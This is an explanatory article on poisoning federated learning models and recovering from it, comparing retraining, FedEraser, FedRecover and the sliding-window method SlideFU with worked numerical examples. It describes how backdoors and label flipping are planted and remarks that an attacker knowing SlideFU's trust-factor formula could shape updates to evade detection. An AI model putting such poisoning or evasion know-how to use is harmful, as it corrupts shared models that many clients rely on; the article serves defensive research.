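# Sliding-window training and rollback against poisoning in federated learning

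## Federated learning, poisoning and the case for rolling back

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the shared model, known as the global model, to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns only the resulting change. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) mentions two systems in use: next-word prediction in Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. This keeps typed messages and loan records off the server, but it also means the server cannot check the data behind any contribution, so an attacker who controls a client can send any numbers.

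Most defences are designed to keep poisoned updates out of the model. Fewer papers examine whether the server can recover from updates that get through by resuming training from an earlier copy of the model, and how far back it must go.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. In round t the server sends the current global model, θ_(t−1), to a set of clients, often a random sample. Client k adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the errors on its own n_k examples. Its update, u_k, is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. The server then averages the updates, weighting each client by the size of its dataset, and adds the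 result to the global model:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + Σ_k (n_k / n) · u_k

Here n is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' finished models instead of their changes, which gives the same result because the weights sum to one.

Real models can have millions of parameters or more, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The parameter starts at θ_0 = 1. The value that best fits each client's data is 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, and one round of local training moves the parameter halfway from its starting value to the client's best value. A therefore sends an update of +1.0, B sends +0.5 and C sends +1.5. The weighted average is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.95, so θ_1 = 1 + 0.95 = 1.95.

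If an attacker controls C and sends +20 instead, the average becomes 0.5 + 0.15 + 4 = 4.65 and θ_1 jumps to 5.65, a value that no client's data support. Plain federated averaging puts no limit on the size of an update.

### Three kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means sending updates intended to damage the global model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. The attacker's aim strongly affects what the server can notice.

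Untargeted poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. In its crudest form, malicious clients submit random noise instead of a trained update. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls untargeted poisoning "availability poisoning" in its classification of attacks on machine learning, and notes that ordinary performance measures such as accuracy usually reveal it.

Label flipping is more selective. The attacker relabels training examples of one class as another and lets the client train normally on the falsified data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 clients training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When dogs were relabelled as cats on 40% of the clients, the final model classified none of the test set's dogs correctly, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.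 Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by at most ten points, and a model that never predicts "dog" probably classifies some extra cats correctly.

A backdoor is narrower still. The attacker plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger or feature the attacker chose. The trigger may be a patch of white pixels in the corner of an image, or something that occurs naturally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a CIFAR-10 model classify cars with racing stripes as birds. One malicious client among a hundred, selected for a single round, was enough. The backdoor's success rate rose to almost 100% at once and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the normal task did not fall.

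The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. Cao and colleagues first remove the test inputs that truly have that label, since the model could classify them that way without the trigger. They then add the trigger to the rest and count how many receive the chosen label.

A backdoored model keeps its normal accuracy for two reasons. First, an ordinary test set contains few or no triggered inputs. For example, only 21 of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, about 0.04%, show cars with racing stripes. Second, the attacker mixes correctly labelled examples with the backdoored ones during training, so the poisoned update still trains the model on the normal task. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, therefore rates backdoors as harder to detect than label flipping.

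*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference in a benchmark of 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table gives its averages over all the defences for CIFAR-10 and for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | 95.1% | – |
| Random noise (untargeted) | 50.3% | – | 66.5% | – |
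| Label flipping | 70.1% | 9.1% | 91.5% | 26.6% |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger | 69.7% | 74.2% | 94.2% | 73.3% |

Someone watching only accuracy would catch the noise but could easily miss the backdoor, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one on MNIST. The averages cover defences of very unequal strength. On MNIST, mean attack success across the label-flipping and backdoor attacks ranged from 18.8% under the best defence to 81.2% under the worst. The low success of label flipping also fits with *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, which reports that averaging with honest updates can dilute mislabelled data until the attack has little effect.

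### Why expelling the attacker does not clean the model

Cao and colleagues point out that a detector needs enough updates from a client to classify it with confidence, and by then the client has often already damaged the global model. Barring the client from future rounds leaves that damage in place.

Deleting the attacker's updates from the record and adding up what the honest clients sent fails because some of the honest updates are corrections of the attacker's damage. In round 2 of the three-client example, A and B receive the poisoned value 5.65 and send updates of −1.325 and −1.825 to move it back towards their own data. Suppose the server now expels C, returns to θ_0 = 1 and replays only the stored updates of A and B, with weights 0.625 and 0.375. The parameter rises to 1.81 in round 1 and falls to 0.30 in round 2. Had A and B trained afresh in round 2, it would have reached 2.22,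 on the way to the 2.63 at which it would eventually settle. The replay ends further from 2.63 than the untrained model was.

Experiments on real networks show the same thing. Cao and colleagues replayed the honest clients' stored updates without any new training and got models that did little better than random guessing. Cai, Gu and Lei (2025), in *Defending Federated Learning System from Poisoning Attacks via Efficient Unlearning*, ran the same test and concluded that the attack had poisoned the honest clients' updates too. That describes the outcome fairly, but poisoning may not be the only cause. An update is a correction to one particular model and fits badly on any other, so removing an honest client would create some of the same mismatch. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, make the general point that deleting a client's past updates is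 insufficient because later states of the model depend on them. The attackers in Cao and colleagues' experiments also poisoned every round from the start. If an attack began late, the updates stored before it would still be sound.

The server could also keep the poisoned model and continue training without C. This works well in the example because A and B halve the remaining error every round. Tolpegin and colleagues also found that a model could still converge to good accuracy if label flipping stopped early in training. But honest training directly corrects only behavior that causes errors on honest clients' data. If no honest client holds an image with the trigger, the backdoor causes no such errors. It may still fade as other training shifts the parameters, but how quickly varies a good deal from case to case.

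### Retraining from scratch and the search for something cheaper

The reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch. The server returns to the initial model and repeats the whole training without the expelled clients. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, 40 malicious clients out of 100 planted a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%, even though the server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Retraining reduced the attack success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on normal inputs.

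Retraining required a second full run of 2,000 rounds, so each of the 60 remaining clients had to compute 2,000 new updates, 120,000 in all. This would be harder for phones than for a server farm, because McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, in a small number of rounds per day. If every phone took part in every round, at five rounds a day, retraining would take more than a year. A deployment that samples its clients would finish sooner, but it would still face a problem that Ng and colleagues raise, which is that retraining assumes the original clients are still available. Retraining also excludes only the clients the server has expelled, so any attacker it missed takes part again.

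Retraining from scratch therefore serves mainly as a standard of comparison. Federated unlearning removes a client's influence from a trained global model, and Ng and colleagues define its goal as a model that performs as closely as possible to the retrained one. For a poisoned model, performance has to include the attack success rate, because a model with a backdoor can be as accurate on normal inputs as a model without one. Cao and colleagues thus require a recovered model to match the retrained one on both accuracy and attack success rate.

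Much of this research grew out of privacy law, especially the right to have one's data erased. A person who asks for erasure can usually help with it, but an attacker will not, as *FedUP* (2025) stresses. Malicious updates also overlap with honest ones, which makes the harm hard to isolate. *FedUP* sets to zero the large parameters on which the latest malicious and honest updates differ most. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) instead estimates the attackers' overall effect on the model from their recent updates, subtracts it, and then lets the remaining clients resume training. Both methods try to repair the poisoned model.

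### The window idea and its timeline

Another approach, the sliding window, limits rollback to the most recent rounds. The server keeps the global models and the clients' updates from those rounds and discards older ones. When clients are suspected of poisoning, the server expels them and rolls back, replacing the current global model with the oldest stored copy, or checkpoint. The remaining clients train one new round from that checkpoint. The server then rebuilds the rest of the window by calibration, which keeps the length of each stored update but replaces its direction with a newly computed one. Cai and colleagues call their version SlideFU and by default use a window of three rounds in a 50-round training run. The scheme needs little storage and almost no extra work from the clients, but the server must see each client's update separately. Secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals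 only the sum of the updates, would prevent this.

Cai and colleagues justify the short memory by arguing that only a small amount of recent information matters much for recovery. Three years earlier, Cao and colleagues had raised the opposite worry, that the server may be unable to simply roll back to a clean model because it does not know in which round the attack began.

θ_t denotes the global model after round t. Suppose the first poisoned update arrives in round a and the server detects the attack in round d, so the detection delay is d − a rounds. If the window holds W rounds, the oldest model the server can restore is θ_(d−W), and d − W is the rollback point. The last model free of the attack is θ_(a−1). For example, if an attack begins in round 40 and the server detects it in round 60, a ten-round window allows the server to restore θ_50, but the last clean model was θ_39.

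## Recovering a model by replaying stored updates

Windowed recovery takes most of its techniques from two earlier methods, FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Federated Unlearning* (2020), and FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022. In both, the server stores the clients' updates during training. After removing the suspected clients, it returns to the initial model, θ_0, and works forward through the stored updates, correcting each one before applying it. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) places the two methods in the same family. The main difference is that the remaining clients correct the updates in FedEraser, while the server does most of the correcting in FedRecover.

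### Why the old updates need correcting

Replaying the stored updates of A and B without correction failed in the three-client example because those updates depended partly on C's. Liu and colleagues call this dependence of later updates on earlier ones forward coupling. FedEraser and FedRecover both make some use of the later updates, so *Update Selective Parameters* (2024) goes too far in concluding that removing one update from an early round makes all the later ones useless.

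Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, give an exact formula for what a removed client leaves behind. Let δ_T be the difference, after T rounds, between the model trained with the client and the model trained without it. Then

δ_T = Σ_t (A_(T−1) ⋯ A_(t+1)) · b_t

Here b_t is the discrepancy that the client's presence introduces directly in round t, and each matrix A describes how one later round of training transforms the discrepancies it inherits. The formula comes from a setting where each client holds only part of the model, but it requires only that every round be a smooth function of the state before it. Re-averaging the honest updates treats every matrix A as if it left those discrepancies unchanged. In the example, this removes client C's contribution but keeps the parts of clients A and B's updates that counteracted it.

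Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch without any attack. They removed one ordinary client out of 20 and added up the stored updates of the rest. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had an accuracy of 40.8%, compared with about 57% after retraining. On a set of shopping records the gap was smaller, with 91.3% compared with 94.9%. Both results are far better than the near-random models that Cao and colleagues got after an attack, so poisoning probably makes the mismatch much worse but is not its only cause.

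### FedEraser: old lengths, new directions

During training with FedEraser, the server stores all clients' updates once every Δt rounds. Liu and colleagues set Δt to 2, so their server keeps rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on. To remove a client, the server starts from θ_0 and applies the remaining clients' round 1 updates unchanged, because they were computed from θ_0, which the removed client had not influenced. For each later stored round, the server sends the rebuilt model so far to the remaining clients, who train it briefly and return fresh updates. The server uses these to calibrate the stored updates, averages the results by dataset size and adds the average to the rebuilt model.

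Written as a formula, calibration is:

calibrated update = ‖stored update‖ × (fresh update / ‖fresh update‖)

The double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a model has two parameters and a client's stored update is (2, 0), which has length 2. The client trains briefly from the rebuilt model and gets (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 2 gives a calibrated update of (1.2, 1.6). The method takes only the direction from the new training, on the reasoning that a little training is enough to find it and the stored update already gives the distance.

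But the stored length comes from the poisoned run, so the attacker can influence a calibrated update through its length. If the server in the three-client example had stored every round, it would reach 1.81 after round 1, as retraining does. In round 2, the new updates from A and B would both raise the parameter a little. Their stored updates have lengths of 1.325 and 1.825, because in the original run they were undoing C's damage. Calibration applies these lengths to the new upward steps and moves the parameter to 3.33. Retraining would have moved it to 2.22, and the parameter should eventually settle at 2.63. The example is a harsh test, because with one parameter a direction is only a plus or a minus sign, and few attacks move a model so far in one round.

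*Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula unchanged, and SlideFU applies it to the rounds in its window. The paper's proof that the procedure converges assumes fixed limits on the ratio between the stored and fresh lengths, and a step size small enough for the upper limit. For client B above, that ratio is about 19.

FedEraser stores every second round, which halves the number of rounds to rebuild, and in the tests the clients trained for half as long as usual in each of them. Together these should make recovery four times as fast as retraining. Liu and colleagues measured speedups between 3.4 and 4.8 times, and on CIFAR-10 the time fell from 3,010 seconds to 751. Shorter training doesn't reduce traffic, because each client still has to download a model and upload an update in every stored round. With these settings, traffic therefore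 falls by only half.

The rebuilt models were close to the retrained ones in accuracy, differing by an average of 0.61% over four datasets. For a model predicting income from census records, the angle between the rebuilt model's final-layer weights and the retrained model's averaged 3.99 degrees, compared with 10.56 degrees for plain re-averaging. Liu and colleagues also ran membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.951 on the original model to 0.629 on the rebuilt one, slightly below its score on the retrained model.

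How much history the server can skip is less clear. When Liu and colleagues stored updates every ten rounds instead of every round on the shopping records, accuracy on the removed client's data rose from 81.3% to 93.7%. They suspect that some of that client's influence survived. But accuracy on test data, which no client had trained on, rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may just have been better overall.

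Liu and colleagues mention poisoning as a reason for such a method, but their experiments remove only honest clients' data and include no attacker. Membership inference also does not test whether a backdoor has survived.

### FedRecover: estimating what clients would have sent

Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover for poisoning from the start, and wanted to spare the clients even brief training in most rounds. Their server stores the global model and all the updates from every round. It then estimates what each remaining client would have sent had it trained on the rebuilt model:

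new update = stored update + J × (rebuilt model − stored model)

J is a matrix describing how the client's update changes when its starting model changes. Up to sign, it equals the learning rate times the average Hessian along the straight line between the two models. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the client's error. With the true J, the equation is exact for a single training step, by a version of the mean value theorem.

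In the three-client example, each client moves the parameter halfway to its own best value. Raising the starting point by 1 lowers the update by 0.5, so J is −0.5. Suppose C sends +20 again in round 2. The stored model θ_2 is then 8.44, and A's stored update for round 3 is −2.72. The rebuilt model has reached 2.22, so the gap between the models is −6.22 and the correction is +3.11. Adding the correction to A's stored update gives an estimate of 0.39, which is exactly what A would send if it trained from 2.22.

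For a neural network, J varies with the parameters, and its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters, which is too many to store. The server instead approximates J's effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that infers curvature from a few recent observations. Each observation is a round in which the client actually trained on the rebuilt model, so the server can compare the difference between the two models with the difference between the client's two updates. One observation is enough in the example. In round 2 the models differ by −3.84 and A's two updates by +1.92, so J is −0.5. Cao and colleagues use each client's latest two observations.

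The server therefore still requests exact updates on four occasions. In the warm-up, all remaining clients train normally for the first 20 rounds to supply the first observations. These become outdated as the model changes, so all clients train again every tenth round after that, as a periodic correction. In abnormality fixing, the server discards a client's estimated update if any entry exceeds a threshold, and asks that client for the real one. The server derives the threshold from the stored history, so that at most one in a million entries of the remaining clients' original updates would have exceeded it in any round. In final tuning, all clients train in the last five rounds so that recovery does not end on an estimate.

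In a run of 2,000 rounds, this comes to 20 warm-up rounds, 197 corrections and 5 final rounds, or 222 rounds of real training per client, 11% of what retraining requires. Abnormality fixing adds little work in the easier cases. In one backdoor experiment, every client saved between 88.5% and 88.9% of its work, and would have saved 88.9% without any abnormality fixing. Clients save less when their data differ greatly, because the server then rejects more of its estimates.

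Cao and colleagues tested each part's contribution by leaving that part out. The table gives error rates on normal inputs after recovery from the Trim attack, an untargeted attack that pushes the combined update as far as possible from the value it would have without the attack.

| Version of FedRecover | MNIST error | Shopping records error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7% | 13% |
| Without final tuning | 9% | 18% |
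| Without abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| Without periodic correction | 37% | 35% |

They also tried keeping the scheduled exact rounds and dropping the estimates. On MNIST, with the trimmed mean, the error rose from 7% to 61%. A couple of hundred exact rounds were too few to train the model, so the recovery depended heavily on the estimated rounds.

### How far the estimates can drift

Every estimate contains some error, and each later round builds on it. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the total under several assumptions. Each client's error function must be smooth and strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ everywhere. No estimated gradient may be off by more than M. The server must use federated averaging without abnormality fixing, with a small enough learning rate η, and it must have caught every attacker. If recovery and retraining start from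 the same model, the distance between them after t rounds is then at most

ηM · (1 − q^t) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

Each round adds at most ηM to the distance, and the bowl shape shrinks the error from earlier rounds by the factor q. For instance, if ημ is 0.19, q is 0.9 and the distance never exceeds 10ηM, however long training lasts.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover only on neural networks, which they acknowledge are not convex. Without convexity, an old error can grow from round to round, and the poor results without periodic correction suggest that this is a problem in practice. The case for FedRecover therefore rests on the experiments.

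### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST's handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, shopping records, and motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 people. The first three had 100 simulated clients each, and in the fourth each person was a client. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious, and they attacked in every round with either the Trim attack or a backdoor. The server combined updates by federated averaging, the median or the trimmed mean.

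Across these combinations, FedRecover came close to retraining in both error rate and attack success rate. In the MNIST experiment with 40 attackers, it matched retraining's error rate of 7% and attack success rate of 1%, and reduced the clients' work by 88% on average. The 60 remaining clients had to compute roughly 14,000 new updates instead of 120,000.

Attackers the server missed could still send poisoned updates in the exact rounds. Under the Trim attack, the recovered model was about as accurate as one retrained with the same undetected attackers, even when the server missed half of all attackers. The exception was plain federated averaging, where FedRecover's model was less accurate than the retrained one once the server missed 40% or more.

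The 88% saving depends on how much data each client processes per round of retraining. In the main comparison, each client processed one small batch per round, so retraining took many rounds. With 50 batches per round, clients communicated less often, and retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation.

Later comparisons are less favourable. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* tested both methods on a backdoor that 6 of 20 clients had planted in an MNIST model. Before recovery, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered inputs.

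| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on normal inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |

Both methods removed the backdoor almost completely, which Liu and colleagues had not tested for FedEraser. But both lost six or seven points of accuracy and were slower than retraining. FedEraser was slow partly because the chosen settings made it rebuild all 200 rounds instead of skipping every second one. FedRecover was also slow in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024). One round of recovery on MNIST took 2.67 seconds, against 1.47 for a round of retraining, and the model's error fluctuated from round to round.

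These times come from simulations, which count the server's calculations together with the clients' training. FedRecover moves work from the clients to the server, which may justify a longer calculation in a data centre when the clients are phones. The loss of accuracy is harder to discount. One cause may be that clients in both later tests made five passes over their data per round, so their updates combined many training steps, while FedRecover's estimate assumes one. Both comparisons also come from researchers who were proposing a competing method and had less reason to tune FedRecover carefully.

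### A cost that grows with training

Neither method limits how much the server must keep. Both stores grow with the number of clients and the size of the model. FedEraser's also grows with the number of rounds divided by Δt, and FedRecover's with the full number of rounds. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as an obstacle to using storage-based methods in long-running systems.

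Recovery work also grows with the number of training rounds. If training lasts 4,000 rounds instead of 2,000, each client must take part in 422 exact rounds of FedRecover instead of 222, and the server must estimate about twice as many rounds. With Δt at 2, FedEraser needs 2,000 rounds instead of 1,000.

Much of this work can be unnecessary after an attack. Someone who asks for erasure wants their data out of the model entirely, so the server has to go back to before their first update, but a poisoned model needs rebuilding only from the round in which the poisoning began. If the attack starts in round 1,900 of 2,000, the server already has a clean model, θ_1899. FedEraser and FedRecover both discard it and rebuild all 2,000 rounds, although only the last 101 were affected. Jiang and colleagues avoid some of this work by restoring a later checkpoint, which they choose by estimating how much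 the attackers had influenced it.

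## SlideFU: training and recovery inside a window

SlideFU rebuilds at most the last W rounds, however long training has lasted, and the remaining clients train in only one of those rounds. Cai and colleagues designed it for devices with little computing power, and they consider FedEraser and FedRecover too computationally demanding for such devices. They also consider a long recovery risky because it gives any attacker the server has missed more rounds in which to interfere. They say the recovered model "completely eliminates malicious influence".

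### Filling the window

Training begins as ordinary federated averaging. After each round, the server stores the new global model and every client's update, and a pointer moves up one place in the window. When the pointer reaches the top, after W rounds, the server starts detection and recovery. From then on, each new round replaces the oldest one in the window.

The store therefore stays the same size however long training lasts. With the default 50 clients and three-round window, the server holds 150 updates. After 50 rounds, FedRecover would hold 2,500, and FedEraser, which keeps every second round, would hold 1,250.

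Cai and colleagues deliberately combine the updates by plain averaging. A rule that resists extreme values, such as the median, would weaken an attack, but they want the attack to change the model visibly so that the server can detect it. The server then relies on recovery to undo the extra damage. This may be reasonable for attacks that severely reduce accuracy, but a backdoor that hardly affects accuracy produces very little signal to make up for the lost protection.

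The SlideFU paper acknowledges that the start and frequency of real attacks are hard to determine, and argues that a sliding window suits any situation. The window moves forward with training, but it always covers exactly the last W rounds, whether the first poisoned update came two rounds ago or forty.

### The alarm

The server pauses training and looks for attackers when the global model's accuracy shows what Cai and colleagues call "a significant decrease". The operator has to decide how large that is. Accuracy can vary from round to round without any attack, especially when the clients' data differ, so a low threshold causes false alarms. If the threshold is high, the server responds later, and with a three-round window, the last clean model is no longer in the window after a delay of more than two rounds.

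Measuring accuracy also requires labelled test data. An earlier defence scores updates using a clean dataset on the server. Cai and colleagues criticise it as unrealistic for federated learning, but their own alarm seems to need something similar. Clients could instead measure accuracy and report it, but malicious clients could then send false reports.

### Compressing the updates

After an alarm, the server has to work out which clients caused the damage. Comparing updates with millions of parameters is slow, so SlideFU examines only the network's last layer, which produces the model's answer. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that found this layer useful for detection, and reason that differences in the other layers carry through to it.

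The server then uses principal component analysis to describe the last-layer parameters with fewer numbers. It arranges the parameters in a matrix, subtracts the mean of each column and calculates the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures the variation along its eigenvector. The server keeps the p eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix V. Multiplying an update by V reduces it to p numbers.

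For instance, a last layer that turns 128 features into scores for ten classes has 1,290 parameters. If p were 10, the server would compare lists of ten numbers instead.

The server also compresses the last layer of the global model so that it can compare the updates with it. The comparison only makes sense if both use the same V, because otherwise the first of the ten numbers would refer to different directions for the update and the model. Cai and colleagues write a single V in both formulas but call it the projection matrix of the "corresponding parameter", which could mean a separate matrix for each.

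### The trust factor

From the compressed parameters, the server computes a trust factor for each client:

trust factor = γ · cos(update, global model) + (1 − γ) · cos(update, previous update)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weight γ is 0.5 by default, so a client whose update has a cosine of 0.6 with the global model and 0.8 with its own previous update has a trust factor of 0.7.

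Cai and colleagues call the first cosine outlier detection. They reason that averaging makes the global model a rough centre of the clients' contributions, so an update that differs greatly from it is suspect. But the global model is the sum of the random initial parameters and every update so far, and an honest update need not resemble that sum. For example, honest updates will point back if the model has overshot.

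The sign in the paper's formula also presents a difficulty. The formula uses gradients, which point opposite to the updates they produce because the server subtracts them from the model. Taken literally, the first cosine would penalise clients for continuing in the direction the model has been moving. The formula above uses updates, which fits the stated reasoning better.

The second cosine test, misuse detection, is meant to catch clients that send random noise. Two independent random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so such a client's successive updates have a cosine near zero. Compression weakens this test because the cosine of two random vectors with p entries typically differs from zero by about 1/√p, which is 0.03 for 1,290 parameters but 0.5 if only four numbers remain.

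An attacker whose updates keep the same direction is harder to catch. Suppose client C in the three-client example sends +20 in each of the first two rounds. A and B send positive updates in round 1 and negative ones in round 2, as they correct C's damage, and the global model ends at 8.44. C's second update has the same sign as the model and C's first update, so C's trust factor is 1, the highest possible. A and B get −1, the lowest possible, because their second updates have the opposite sign to the model and to their own first updates. Using gradients instead gives all three clients a trust factor of zero. The example is extreme because a cosine can only be 1 or −1 with a single parameter, but the same problem can arise in a large model when honest clients' updates change direction and the attacker's do not.

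Detection went better in the experiments than this example might suggest. Cai and colleagues varied γ and measured how often the server identified the attackers. A moderate γ worked best for both random noise and label flipping, but success fell only slightly when γ was very high or very low, so either cosine alone did nearly as well as the mixture. The attackers in these tests did not shape their updates to earn a high trust factor, but a real attacker who knew the formula could.

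The trust factor uses only the current round and the one before it, so a longer window would not improve the ranking, although Cai and colleagues suggest that several rounds of training help the server identify attackers more accurately.

### Expelling a fixed share

The server ranks the clients by trust factor and expels a fixed percentage from the bottom of the ranking, whatever their scores. Suppose it expels 20% of 50 clients. If 20 clients are malicious, at least ten of them stay. If five are malicious, the server expels at least five honest clients. If none are malicious and accuracy fell for another reason, all ten expelled clients are honest.

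Cai and colleagues expect a few alarms to remove almost all attackers, so the first ranking need not be perfect. But each further alarm requires another marked fall in accuracy. In the meantime, the remaining attackers' earliest updates get older, while the window does not get longer.

A missed attacker also takes part in the recovery. SlideFU limits this to one round of new training, which is the advantage its designers saw in a short recovery. But that round affects the model more than usual, because SlideFU reuses each client's direction for the rest of the window. If the server fails to expel C, and C sends +20 in the new round after sending +20 throughout the window, a three-round recovery repeats that step twice more. With C's weight of 0.2, the three steps push the parameter up by a total of 12.

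### One round of training and a straight line

After the expulsions, the server restores θ_(d−W), and the remaining clients train it for one normal round. The server averages their fresh updates into the first rebuilt model, and the clients take no further part in the recovery.

The server rebuilds the other W − 1 rounds without the clients, using the calibration formula from Liu and colleagues' FedEraser. In FedEraser, clients train again in every stored round after the first, so the directions of their updates can change as the model does. SlideFU's recovery has only one round of real training, so each rebuilt update takes its direction from the one before it. The formula changes only an update's length, so all of a client's rebuilt updates point the same way as its update from that one round.

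The algebra in the proof by Cai and colleagues confirms this. It expresses each client's total contribution as

direction of the retrained update × (its length + the sum of W − 1 stored lengths)

If the retrained update has length 1.0 and the two stored lengths are 0.9 and 0.8, the client contributes a single step of length 2.7 in the direction of its first update. The global model can still change direction slightly, because the server averages updates from many clients and the relative lengths of those updates change from round to round.

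In real training, the updates usually change direction more than that. Suppose a client's true updates all have length 1 but turn by 5 degrees each round. After three rounds, the straight path ends 0.26 away from the true one. After ten rounds, the gap is 3.9, which is about 15 times as large even though the window is only a little more than three times as long.

The stored lengths are another source of error, as they are in FedEraser. Suppose that A, B and C have trained honestly until the parameter settled at 2.90. C then sends +20 in every round of a three-round window, and the server detects the attack at the end of the window. It expels C and returns to the clean model at 2.90. From there the parameter should move towards 2.63, the value that suits A and B. The table follows the indexing in the proof, where each rebuilt update after the first takes its length from the previous stored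 round.

| Round of the window | Stored updates of A and B | Rebuilt updates of A and B | Rebuilt model | Model under real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05, −0.45 | +0.05, −0.45 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 2 | −1.90, −2.40 | +0.05, −0.45 | 2.63 | 2.69 |
| 3 | −3.06, −3.56 | +1.90, −2.40 | 2.91 | 2.66 |

In the third round, SlideFU takes the length of A's large downward correction and applies it in the direction of A's small retrained update, which is upwards. As a result, the rebuilt model ends at 2.91, slightly further from 2.63 than the checkpoint was before the replay began. In FedEraser, the clients' next round of training would start to correct such an error.

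In this example the server would have done better to restore the checkpoint and let A and B train for three normal rounds. That requires two more rounds of training per client than SlideFU does, but it needs neither the old lengths nor a fixed direction. With a window of three rounds, calibration therefore saves each client those two rounds. Cai and colleagues do not include normal retraining from the checkpoint among the methods they compare, so their experiments do not measure how much accuracy calibration loses.

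### The theorem and its starting point

Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the rebuilt model can be from a fully retrained one. They assume that every calibrated update lies within a distance σ of the update the client would have sent in real training. The distance between the two final models is then at most

η · m · (W − 1) · σ

where η is the learning rate and m is the number of remaining clients. The first round adds no error, because the clients really do train in it. In each of the other W − 1 rounds, each of the m clients adds at most ησ, and the proof sums these amounts.

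With a learning rate of 0.0003, a window of three rounds and 30 remaining clients, the limit is 0.018σ. Removing the factor m tightens it to 0.0006σ. The factor is unnecessary because the server takes a weighted average of the updates, with weights that sum to one, so the average error can't exceed the largest single error.

The strength of this guarantee depends on σ, which Cai and colleagues describe only as a finite positive value. Some finite σ always exists, because a finite number of updates can only be a finite distance apart. Without a measurement of σ, the theorem establishes only that the error is finite. σ also tends to grow with the window, so the limit grows faster than the factor W − 1 suggests. For the client whose updates turn by 5 degrees per round, the largest error in any one round is 0.17 with a three-round window and 0.77 with a ten-round window.

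A more serious restriction is the theorem's definition of a fully retrained model. The proof uses θ_0, which normally refers to the untrained model, for the model at the bottom of the window, and starts both the rebuilt and retrained models from it. Any poison in that checkpoint is in both models, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the checkpoint contains a backdoor that W rounds of honest training would not remove, both models can have the backdoor while the distance between them is zero.

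The three-client example shows the size of the omission. Suppose C's attack had begun three rounds earlier, so the oldest model in the window was already at 10.52. Three rounds of real training by A and B would bring the parameter down to 3.61. The theorem limits how far SlideFU's result can be from 3.61, but without C's influence the value would be 2.63.

A limit on the distance to a model retrained from scratch would need a second term:

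distance ≤ ηm(W − 1)σ + distance between retraining from the checkpoint and retraining from scratch

The second term includes everything the attackers did before the window, and the theorem does not bound it. Cai and colleagues argue that after rollback and calibration the model has "almost no correlation" with the removed updates, but at best that applies to updates sent inside the window.

### The experiments

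Cai and colleagues tested SlideFU on the MNIST handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They simulated 50 clients training for 50 rounds, and each client made three passes over its local data per round. The window was three rounds long and γ was 0.5. Either 10 or 20 clients were malicious. In the untargeted attack, these clients corrupted their data and randomly changed the parameters they sent. In the targeted attack, they flipped the labels of particular examples.

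The method is intended for large networks, but the main tests used a network with only two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Cai and colleagues also tried a residual network, which is usually much deeper, and a recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence. They report good recovery on both, even though poisoning affected the recurrent network most.

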